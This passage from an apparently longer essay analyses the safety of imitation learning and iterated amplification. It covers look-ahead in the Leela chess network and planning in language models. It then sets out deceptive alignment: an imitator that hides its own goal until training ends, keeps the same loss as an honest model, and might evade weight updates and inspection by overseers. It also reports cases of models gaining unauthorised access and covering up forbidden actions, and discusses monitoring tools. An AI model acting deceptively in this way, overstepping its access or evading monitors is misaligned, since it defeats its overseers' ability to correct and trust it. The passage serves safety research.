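The danger could also come from a fictional character. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story, as Cohen and Hutter restate it, an imitator of human text comes to treat its own recent words as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story the way such stories go, and humanity dies. Branwen presented this as plausible enough to discuss, not as likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that "people on Earth wrote this" is a better explanation of the training data, though a user could deliberately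 start such a story. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write. No human author knows how to take over the world, so finishing the story wouldn't do it, even if the document were connected to the internet. This answer holds for copies of people, but it gets weaker as amplified overseers learn to write plans that would work. It also doesn't rule out a character who does harm on a smaller scale, which human authors do know how to describe.

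### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess offers something close to a working model of amplification and distillation. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a *policy network*, which gives each legal move in a position a probability. During play, a *tree search* explores many possible continuations, consulting the network at each step, and plays the move it has visited most. The search is much like an amplified overseer, since it consults a fast model many times to reach a better decision than the model's first guess. Training then distils this planner by imitation, using cross-entropy to adjust the policy network to match the share of visits that the search gave each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

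The match isn't exact, because the same network also learns to predict who won each game, and both kinds of training shape the layers that the two outputs share. The search uses those predictions to look for winning moves, so the overseer here is a maximiser. But training scores the network on how well it agrees with the search and predicts results, not on whether it wins.

A network trained to copy the results of a search may learn to look ahead itself, or it may rely on many rules of thumb about what good moves look like. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a chess network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that learned from the searches of an earlier model. Without tree search, the network had to choose each move in a single pass, but it still played at a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

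They wanted positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation, and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. Below, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move.

Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can interfere with one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, choosing changes that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then used a method called *activation patching*. They ran Leela on the altered position, copied the numbers for one square into a run on the original position, and measured how much less likely the correct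 first move became. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration.

They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million comparable numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components seem to compute the moves a piece could make after landing on a square. When the experimenters blocked the relevant ones from receiving information from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.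 They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

These results are strong evidence that Leela's first move depends on a representation of a later one. They aren't quite evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also chose unusually difficult positions, in a game that may favour look-ahead more than most tasks.

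Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how Leela handles alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves about equal probability. Patching the square that one line would use on its third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, the seventh being the player's fourth. The probe's accuracy at seven moves was low, though still better than on an untrained network. In some puzzles, the component that carries information from the third move to the first did the same for the fifth move, which suggests a somewhat general method rather than a separate one for each distance. But the results varied a lot with the pattern of moves, and Cruz could not say whether the network was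 planning or only matching sophisticated patterns.

So a network can acquire at least some internal look-ahead, and probably some comparison of alternatives, by learning to reproduce a search. This supports the second step of Krueger's argument, that copying a planner tends to produce planning. The two studies provide very little evidence about instrumental goals, because Leela's inputs are chess positions and its outputs are chess moves, and neither study tested for objectives beyond the game.

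### When the plan doesn't decide the move

Researchers have also used Leela to test whether look-ahead controls the output. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's move-choosing stage to its earlier layers to see what it would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move and a later layer replaced it. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

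The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The forgotten puzzles differed in the kind of move they required. In 87% of them the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to safe play, such as protecting its own king. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

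The cautious moves were errors of imitation. Sandmann and colleagues took the search used in Leela's training and ran it on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average, so a perfect copy would have played that move. They also gave the network the positions that would follow from each move, and in 97% of cases it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it had played.

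If a planner seeking to win controlled Leela's output, this shouldn't happen so often. Look-ahead appears to be one influence among several, and habits that usually work in ordinary games can outweigh it. That is closer to the simulated planner than the controlling one, although Leela isn't simulating any person's plan. The result is also relevant to Krueger's third step. Leela did recover the planning process wrongly, but in these puzzles it played more timidly than the search it copied, which is the opposite of a planner that has lost its limits.

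Leela erred towards caution because caution is usually right in chess, but a model that copied an aggressive negotiator might err towards aggression. The result also counts against Cohen and Hutter's claim that a learner would avoid a cumbersome mixture of explanations. Leela seems to contain such a mixture, using look-ahead in some positions and habit in others. If so, another network could in principle plan like a person in most situations and without limits in a few.

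With enough search, the full engine found the winning moves in forgotten puzzles despite the network's bad first guess. This is mildly encouraging for iterated amplification, because an amplified overseer may be able to correct some of its helpers' habits, and its corrected answers become the next model's training data. But most questions that people would ask an overseer don't have a clear result to search for, as chess does.

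### Planning inside language models

Evidence that transformers can learn optimisation dates back to at least 2023, when Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported that small ones could carry out a learning procedure such as gradient descent within a single pass, for example to fit a line to examples in their input. Jenner and colleagues point out that such work used simple tasks and models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Language models that people use are a harder case. Rhyming poetry has become the standard test for them, because a model may need to prepare for a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line.

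In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey's team found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the team suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it. Injecting "green" made the model end the line with a word that didn't rhyme.

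This result is vivid, but it comes from a few examples in one closed model. Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including *base* models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. The base models matter most here because predicting human text is about as pure a copying objective as large models have.

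Maar and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's internal activity after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another. Adding that difference at the end of the first line pushed the model towards the second rhyme. In one case, a model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. It produced the planned rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the line had been leading up to it. The effects appeared in every model they tested but were weaker in base models and small ones. A similar push during question answering changed whether a model wrote "a" or "an" before it reached the noun. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among language models.

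Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more cautious. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it both to write the word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably did so, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in failed cases made it more likely.

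That is planning one word ahead. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could change the larger models' rhyme about 40% of the time, but the altered middle of the line made the new rhyme no more likely than the original middle did. They concluded that the models represent the coming rhyme sound but rarely choose earlier words to lead up to it. The tests may explain part of their disagreement with Maar and colleagues, because Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. That could hide any effect the earlier words had on the rhyme.

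*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separates information that a model contains from information that it uses. In the largest models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme far better than probes on the following words. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models drew on the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. Still, the difference between the probe and replacement results is a reason not to treat all information that predicts later text as a plan.

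These experiments give strong evidence that language models internally plan a word or short phrase ahead, but the evidence that they plan a whole line is uncertain. They also suggest that planning increases with model size, so models of 14 or even 70 billion parameters may be a poor guide to much larger ones. None of the experiments tested for, or found, a goal that lasted beyond the text being written. A model that plans to say "rabbit" does so to write the couplet, as a person would.

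Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might be slow to appear when a model is trained to copy text. During ordinary training, a model predicts each word with the correct earlier words in front of it. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model doesn't have to continue from its own mistake. A model that learns by reinforcement on its own writing has to continue from whatever it wrote, so it may face more pressure to plan. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, imitation has an advantage over approval-based training that is unrelated to ratings.

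Iterated amplification might lose some of that advantage. A model can finish a couplet tolerably without planning, and most human text includes much of the reasoning behind it. In distillation, the student doesn't see the overseer's working and has to reach a well-planned answer in one step. That is more like Leela's task than ordinary text prediction, and Leela learned to look ahead. Developers could reduce the pressure to plan internally by training the student on the overseer's working as well as its answers, so that more of the planning is in words people can read.

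## Whether an imitator could be deceptive

A planner with its own goal would normally give itself away during training, because it would write things that the overseer wouldn't. It could avoid this by copying the overseer on purpose until training was over. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in their 2019 paper on learned optimisers and called it *deceptive alignment*. For an imitator that answers questions about the two transit designs, the argument goes like this:

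1. Training produces a network containing an agent with its own goal, such as getting design A built. The goal extends beyond the current question.
2. The network can also work out what the overseer would write.
3. The agent knows that it is part of a model in training, and that each update shifts the model towards the overseer's answers.
4. If the agent argued for design A now, the updates might remove its goal. It therefore gives the overseer's answers, including those that favour design B.
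5. Later, the city relies on the model and nobody is updating it. The agent starts writing whatever will get design A built.

On AXRP, Hubinger said this becomes a particular problem once developers are good at *adversarial training*, or training on cases chosen to expose a model's mistakes. In his example, an agent's goal is to reach a green arrow, but training rewards it for reaching the end of a maze. If the agent heads for the arrow, developers can correct it by training it on mazes where the arrow isn't at the end. An agent that understands the training will go to the end of those mazes too, and wait until training is over to pursue the arrow.

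### Two models with the same loss

Let $h$ be the probability that a simulation of the overseer gives some answer, and $d$ the probability that the agent would give it in pursuit of its own goal. Let $g$, between 0 and 1, be how far the agent lets the simulation decide. The model's probability of giving the answer is then

$$p = g\,h + (1-g)\,d$$

A deceptive imitator keeps $g$ at 1 whenever it believes it is in training. Its probabilities on training questions are then exactly $h$, as are those of an honest imitator with the same simulation, so the two have equal cross-entropy. They also match on any test that the deceptive imitator mistakes for training. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. As with any two models that match in training, which one developers get depends on the kinds of mechanism that the training method tends to produce.

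The agent has to be good at recognising training. Suppose it mistakes one training question in 10,000 for real use, and makes the overseer's answer a thousand times less likely on that question. The average loss rises by only 0.0007 nats, which developers would probably miss. But training would still respond to each mistake, so an agent that wanted to survive would have to wait until it was very sure it was in real use before answering differently.

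Developers could keep training the model while people use it. Hubinger replied on AXRP that the model still has to answer each new question before anyone can correct it. Continued training helps if the damage is reversible, but it comes too late if the first bad action is a catastrophe.

In iterated amplification, a deceptive imitator could mislead the overseer long before developers release anything to the public. After each round, the model assists the overseer, and its answers influence what the next model learns to copy. However, bad advice at that stage might also expose the imitator.

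### What the agent would have to believe

Cohen and Hutter think the argument fails for imitators. They point out that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and that the paper says only that deceptive alignment might happen. They say that Hubinger, who commented on their paper, thinks the argument applies to every kind of machine learning. They reply that computer scientists don't normally accept claims about one algorithm based on examples from another.

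Their first counterargument is about step 3 and resembles their reply about the attention-director. An agent inside an imitator exists only because it helps the network predict people, and it does this entirely within a single run of the network. It doesn't need to consider whether its world continues after the next update, and it never observes the network changing anything outside itself.

To worry about an update, the agent would also have to identify with a certain set of weights on a certain computer and care what those weights do tomorrow. Cohen and Hutter say that an agent can't work out from physics alone, however much it knows, what to count as itself. A planner only has to know what each available action would lead to, and today's planning algorithms seem to work without any concept of self. A deceptive agent therefore needs extra beliefs that don't improve its predictions, which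 makes it more complicated than the original argument assumes and less likely to emerge.

This is a good reason not to expect deception by default, but it doesn't rule deception out. Language models can learn the facts needed for step 3 from text about AI, though ordinary text prediction gives an agent little reason to apply them to itself.

Imitative amplification gives an imitator more reason to model itself and its training. The overseer consults copies of the model, so predicting what the overseer will write partly means predicting the copies' answers, and a model that recognises itself in them has an advantage. The training data also show the model's influence, because its earlier answers shaped what the overseer wrote in the next round. Cohen and Hutter's claim that the agent never observes its own influence was about imitating people, and it is much weaker here. Even so, an agent could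 know all this and still aim only to get the current prediction right. It isn't clear why imitation would give it a goal that extends beyond that prediction.

### Whether training would wear the agent away

The second counterargument is about step 4. In a deceptive network, one part predicts what the overseer would write. Another part, the agent, only has to let that answer through during training, and Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that". Training with any common preference for simple models should therefore replace the agent with a constant "yes". Even without such a preference, the network would predict better if it used the agent's weights for something else, such as spotting exceptions to its usual predictions.

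They also doubt that the agent could protect itself. An update changes a huge number of weights at once, and the agent can effectively influence it only by approving the simulated answer or not. Training corrects the agent if it doesn't approve, and even if it does, the update is very unlikely to leave its weights exactly as they were. Over many updates, the agent should lose its ability to pursue its goal.

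The formula above supports part of this. Suppose the network computes $g$ with the usual S-shaped function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The pressure that likelihood training puts on the agent's weights through $g$ is proportional to $g(1-g)$. When the overseer's answer is more likely under the simulation than under the agent's plan, this pressure pushes $g$ up, towards constant approval. But at $g = 0.9$ the factor is 0.09, and at $g = 0.999999$ it is about a millionth. Once the agent approves with near certainty, the loss almost stops changing the weights behind that decision, so the agent might survive by being very sure, without steering the updates.

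Something else would then have to remove it. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update unless the gradient of the loss offsets the shrinkage. If each update shrank unused weights by one part in 100,000, they would be below 1% of their original size after 500,000 updates. Training could also repurpose them to improve predictions, as Cohen and Hutter expect. Both processes support their conclusion, but they take time, and developers might deploy the model before they finish.

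Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive because it depends on the design of the network, and they have more confidence in arguments that hold for any design. If parts of a network share weights, or if the network runs the same part repeatedly, the agent and the simulation may overlap. The argument still applies to weights that only the agent uses, but the agent might be entirely inside the simulation.

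They compare the agent in that case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist behind a piece of music. If developers stop training the network on music, its weights gradually specialise in pictures and it gets worse at naming artists. They argue that weights that both imitate people and decide whether to imitate them will likewise come to specialise in imitation.

The comparison is imperfect because an imitator of people who plan must also plan, so training would preserve much of what the agent uses. Imitation doesn't similarly require the agent's separate goal or its rule for when to act on that goal. Sharing the planning routine makes deception easier to maintain, but it doesn't explain why the goal and the rule would be there.

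### An agent with work to do

The second counterargument assumes that the agent only approves a finished simulation. If the agent helped produce the simulation, for instance by deciding what to think about next, replacing it with a constant would make predictions worse, so training would keep it. The case against deception would then rest on the first counterargument, that such an agent has no reason to care about anything beyond its prediction.

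Researchers have debated online whether training on human thought would eventually produce an agent like this. One participant argued that in the limit it gives "a powerful mesa-optimizer that figures out how to imitate them". Another agreed that this could happen but thought the key issue was timing, because if models became superhuman before then, people could use them safely for a while. He distinguished a model that optimises in order to imitate from one that optimises only because it imitates people who do. He thought the language models of the time looked like the second kind, since it was much easier to get them to solve hard problems by having them imitate a person solving one.

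A third participant gave a reason to expect a change. An honest simulation of a person needs something like a description of a brain, which is very long. A reasoner could use a shorter description if it worked out what people are like from wider knowledge, such as how they evolved. The participant thought reasoning this sophisticated would require an agent with goals. A preference for short descriptions might then favour the agent before models could infer facts about human brains in this way.

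Another commenter objected that a network has limited computation for each answer, and reasoning from first principles uses a lot of it. The reply was that an agent would add little to the computation already needed to simulate a brain. Neither side could say at what level of ability the change would come. If the argument is right, it would come sooner with stronger overseers, because they are harder to simulate directly.

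### Amplifying a copy of Bob

Hubinger doesn't think good behaviour is enough to make a model safe. In another online discussion, participants considered Bob, a smart and trustworthy person whom people would like to copy and speed up a million times. Hubinger wrote that a model that behaves like Bob, with no other guarantee, is "clearly not a safe model to amplify". He thought it probably wasn't safe even to train, because developers would probably have a learned optimiser whose objective merely happened to produce Bob-like behaviour.

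He added that even a model that sincerely tried to imitate an amplified Bob could be dangerous. For example, it might seize more computers to simulate him more accurately. Hubinger proposed aiming for an imitator whose objective concerns only its own outputs, and whose idea of what counts as an output stays the same whatever it learns about the world. He cited a proof by the researcher Alex Turner that the general incentive to gather resources disappears when an objective depends on an agent's actions and observations rather than on the state of the world. He listed some remaining problems, such as how the imitator should treat other agents, but thought they had solutions.

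This safe imitator closely resembles the agent that Cohen and Hutter describe, which cares about its prediction and nothing that happens afterwards. They think imitation tends to produce such an agent, because anything more is wasted effort. Hubinger thinks developers have to aim for it and then check that they got it. His view is stronger for amplification, because a mistaken assumption about one model would carry over into every overseer that used it. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic still, and expected copies of Bob to be too inaccurate for such heavy use.

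### Beings inside a hypothesis

In 2016, Christiano described a stranger way for a predictor to go wrong. His argument is about an ideal Bayesian predictor, which assigns a weight to every program that could have produced its data. It starts from the *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior, which Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defines as a weighting of programs by the length of their descriptions. Each extra bit of description halves a program's starting weight.

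Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings might realise that people elsewhere use such a predictor to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output a sequence that matches those people's data, followed by a well-timed false continuation. A predictor that gave their program enough weight would make the false prediction. An imitator built this way might act like a person for years and then, at a critical moment, take a step towards building an AI that served the beings.

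The beings wouldn't need to use many resources on this. Christiano suggested that a civilisation could choose at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of trying. That would add only about seven bits to their explanation.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings are an unnecessary complication. To match data from Earth, the beings have to pick them from all the data they might want to imitate. But a program could sample from the same collection directly, without describing how the beings evolve and why they would imitate data. Both explanations then have to specify which world the data come from and where in that world someone recorded them, which takes the same number of bits in each. The direct explanation should therefore be simpler and have more weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, people should believe it about their own lives too.

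In an online exchange with Christiano in 2021, Cohen estimated the cost of each part in bits.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings evolve | 18 |
| The program's output hasn't started yet | 18 |
| The beings correctly guess how to control it | 40 |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to decision-makers elsewhere | 15 |
| They plan to deviate later | 5 |
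| **Total with beings** | **96** |
| **Sampling such data directly** | **30** |

A difference of 66 bits gives the direct explanation about 70 billion billion times as much weight as the first. But Cohen was very unsure of the figures. His ranges allow the first explanation to need as few as 47 bits, if every part of it is at the low end, and the direct one to need as many as 100.

Christiano thought the 40 bits in particular were unnecessary. The beings could make something conspicuous, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, and a short program could search possible worlds for signals of that kind. Cohen agreed that this would need far fewer bits. His first guess was that searching for signals and searching for important data differed by only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano still expected the signals to be simpler. He also found it surprising, though not indefensible, to assign 20 bits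 to the last two decisions together, which means only one civilisation in a million would make them.

Cohen and Hutter did not settle the matter with Christiano. They say he seemed to accept their point about what it takes to locate the data, but they have since struggled to get clarity from him. They also say he thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

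Others have also found the argument hard to judge. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. A commenter replied that the beings might understand a predictor well enough to manipulate it without being able to run it. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* starts from the view that a predictor which takes such beings seriously is reasoning well, so there is no attack. Its author later changed their mind somewhat.

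A neural network has far too little computation to simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves, so for imitators that developers can build, this worry is weaker than the worry about an ordinary deceptive agent. But the two arguments have the same structure, since both involve an explanation that fits all the data so far and then fails to fit later data. An imitator that asks people for help when its leading explanations disagree could offer some protection against both.

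### Deception in current models

Current AI systems sometimes deceive people. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These cases don't show that pure imitation would produce a deceptive imitator because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, developers make today's leading language models by applying reinforcement learning to a predictive model. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can reinforce dishonest ways of getting them.

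The incidents also don't fit the deceptive-alignment argument very well. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributes this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model hiding a long-term goal would have had good reason to behave well in a test.

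A more direct experiment would compare strong models trained only to predict with the same models after reinforcement learning. If only the second group schemed, that would support the case for imitation, though only at that level of ability. If both groups schemed, the cause might still be harmless, because a model that predicts human text will sometimes imitate a liar. Researchers would need to find out whether the deception served the goals of the imitated character or goals of the model's own.

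### Looking inside the model

Since a deceptive imitator's answers look right, Hubinger proposes inspecting how it produces them. His overview describes two safeguards that could be added to imitative amplification. In one, *intermittent oversight*, the overseer inspects the new model each time the target of imitation changes. The overseer uses tools that reveal the model's internal workings and deliberately tries to make it misbehave. If the model fails, developers fix the problem or try another approach. The overseer is at least as strong as any overseer that the model learned to copy. The model might still be stronger than the overseer, because it may find a more efficient way to do what its overseers did. It may also be easier for a model to hide deception than for an overseer to find it.

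Even imperfect checks like these could help a lot. If each round has a 5% chance of producing a deceptive model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one appears over ten rounds. If each inspection independently catches nine deceptive models in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 5%. But a model that got through would help the next overseer with its inspection, so later checks would no longer be independent.

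Hubinger thinks it may be easier to check for *myopia* than for deception. A myopic imitator chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what HCH would say, and not by the answer's consequences. A deceptive imitator cares about consequences, so it would fail the check. Banning all internal optimisation wouldn't work, because a model has to do something like optimisation to predict what a planner will do. A check for myopia allows the model to simulate planning as long as the plan's consequences don't determine the model's output. Someone would still need to distinguish simulated planning from planning that determines the output inside a real network.

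Intermittent oversight has a timing problem. A model may become deceptive between inspections and start to disguise its reasoning. *Relaxed adversarial training* tries to prevent this by including the overseer's inspection in the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \times \text{the overseer's estimated probability of catastrophe}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Hubinger hopes this would steer the model away from deception throughout training, so that it never becomes deceptive. It might also produce models that are easier to inspect, though it could take much more of the overseer's time.

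But the second term is a score from the overseer, and imitation was attractive mainly because it had no such score. Training could lower the estimated probability of catastrophe by making the model safer, or by making its internal workings look safer than they are. Hubinger recognises this risk and calls it overfitting to the oversight. Intermittent oversight puts much less pressure on the model, because developers use each inspection only to accept or reject the model. Retraining and inspecting again until a model passed would restore some of that pressure.

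Imitation keeps some advantage over approval even with the extra term. Hubinger notes that the main objective in approval-based amplification already rewards a model for fooling the person, which could make the model more likely to hide things during an inspection. But approval might also train more helpful assistants, and so produce a stronger inspector.

Inspection tools have improved since Hubinger's 2020 overview. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, describes a method called natural language autoencoders. One model describes another's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release to look for signs of test awareness. They found such signs in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned being tested. Part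 of step 3 is therefore detectable even when it doesn't appear in a model's output. But the method also reported test awareness in about 4% of ordinary-use controls, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence. Test awareness also doesn't show that a model has a secret goal.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people have less of it to read. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

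The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A deceptive imitator's answers in training would match an honest model's, so these tools would have to be the main defence against it.

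## Unfamiliar situations for the overseer and the imitator

A model can do well in training and badly in use without being deceptive. Its own small mistakes may lead it into situations where the overseer never had to act. The overseer may behave badly in strange situations, and then a perfect copy will too. Or a situation may be so new that the demonstrations fit several different predictions of what the overseer would do.

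### Small mistakes that compound

Each choice in a long answer affects what comes next. Suppose an imitator draws up a construction schedule for a transit line in 100 steps. Given one of the overseer's own half-finished schedules, it gets the next step wrong one time in 1,000. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would average 0.1 mistakes per schedule. But a mistake at step 20 produces a half-finished schedule unlike any the overseer wrote, and the imitator has never learned how to continue one of those. The imitator has a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake, and if it gets every later step wrong too, it averages 4.9 mistakes per schedule.

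Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound on this effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's error rate in situations the expert gets into, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the total cost of a run, with each step costing at most 1. Then

$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound allows 10 extra mistakes, and the worst case reaches it. An average error rate of 0.001 could mean that the imitator gets the first step wrong 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes on the expert's path. A tenth of its schedules could then be wrong from beginning to end.

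Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). A model first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then does the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the model reached. Developers add these records to the earlier data, train a new model on everything, and repeat. After enough rounds, the number of extra mistakes is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage at once, $u$ is about 1, and the schedule has about 0.1 extra mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, $u$ can be as large as 100, and DAgger offers no improvement. The error rate $\varepsilon$ here also covers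 situations the learner got itself into, which may be harder, so it could be higher than 0.001.

DAgger worked better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. It is still imitation, because the expert provides actions and never a score. On-policy distillation does something similar for language models, using a teacher's probabilities instead of an expert's actions. However, DAgger relies on experts knowing what to do in situations they would never have got into themselves. Someone who always surveys the ground before tunnelling may not know how to fix a schedule that puts the tunnelling first.

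### When the square disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary likelihood training can often avoid the squared penalty without any such queries. The reason is easiest to see when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose that training chooses among a million policies, one of which is exactly the expert's. A policy that leaves the expert's path in more than one run in 1,000 is unlikely to match thousands of complete runs. After 18,400 recorded runs, there is about a 99% chance that no such policy still fits the data. Whichever policy training picks then averages at most 0.1 mistakes per 100-step run. In general, the extra cost is at most about

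$$\frac{T \ln |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies and $n$ the number of recorded runs. It grows with the length of the task, but not with its square.

The imitator's shortfall again grows with the square of the task's length if the model uses a separate policy for each step. This can also happen if the expert's behaviour varies from run to run, unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with task length in tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Their results on text generation were similar but less clear.

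Amplification may not meet these conditions. Overseers vary, and a student may be too small to represent its overseer's policy exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the performance of plain imitation depended strongly on task length in simulated robot tasks, while DAgger's depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had seen little such dependence when the student could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that a student's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

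Compounding errors can be worse in physical control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that, when actions vary continuously, errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure. It therefore studies changes outside the learning procedure, such as having the model commit to several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory demonstrations. Compounding seems milder when actions are discrete, as words are. Even so, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, reports that every form of plain imitation is limited by errors that lead the model into situations its demonstrations don't cover.

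When an imitator fails in an unfamiliar situation, the failure should usually be an accident, because the imitator isn't searching for anyone's weaknesses. But it's hard to predict what a network will do far from its training data, especially since narrow fine-tuning can change its behaviour broadly. An accident can also be very serious if nobody can undo it.

### People on strange inputs

More demonstrations help an imitator match its overseer, but they don't correct the overseer's own failures. Machine learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to expect human values to be any more robust. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a person as a badly designed AI that nobody has tested for safety outside a small range of situations.

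In an online discussion, Dai gave the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Is it acceptable to shut the game down, and does it matter whether the player saves it first or whether identical creatures are living in other copies? Dai thought gut feelings trained on ordinary life were unreliable here. Always keeping the game running isn't safe either, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. A commenter defended instincts, arguing that they protect people from their own reasoning, as when someone's grand theory implies that mass killing is right but they feel that it is wrong. Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other.

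That seems right, but an overseer in a large tree may have little chance to use either. Someone who sees only one small calculation may not realise it concerns sentient creatures. Amplification is also supposed to answer questions that people can't, so overseers will probably see strange inputs more often than most people do.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that in iterated amplification, some people train the system and others use it. Developers can prepare the trainers and design around their remaining weaknesses, but they can't replace the users with trained supervisors. Even a faithful imitator of a careful overseer could therefore give a user arguments or technologies that gradually corrupt the user's values, without anyone intending it.

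### How corruption spreads through a tree

An input might also turn an overseer against the project. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders gives the examples of misleading philosophical arguments, blackmail and the human equivalent of an image that fools a classifier. An outsider could hide such an attack in a question, or a copy of the overseer could become corrupted by chance and then spread the attack to other copies.

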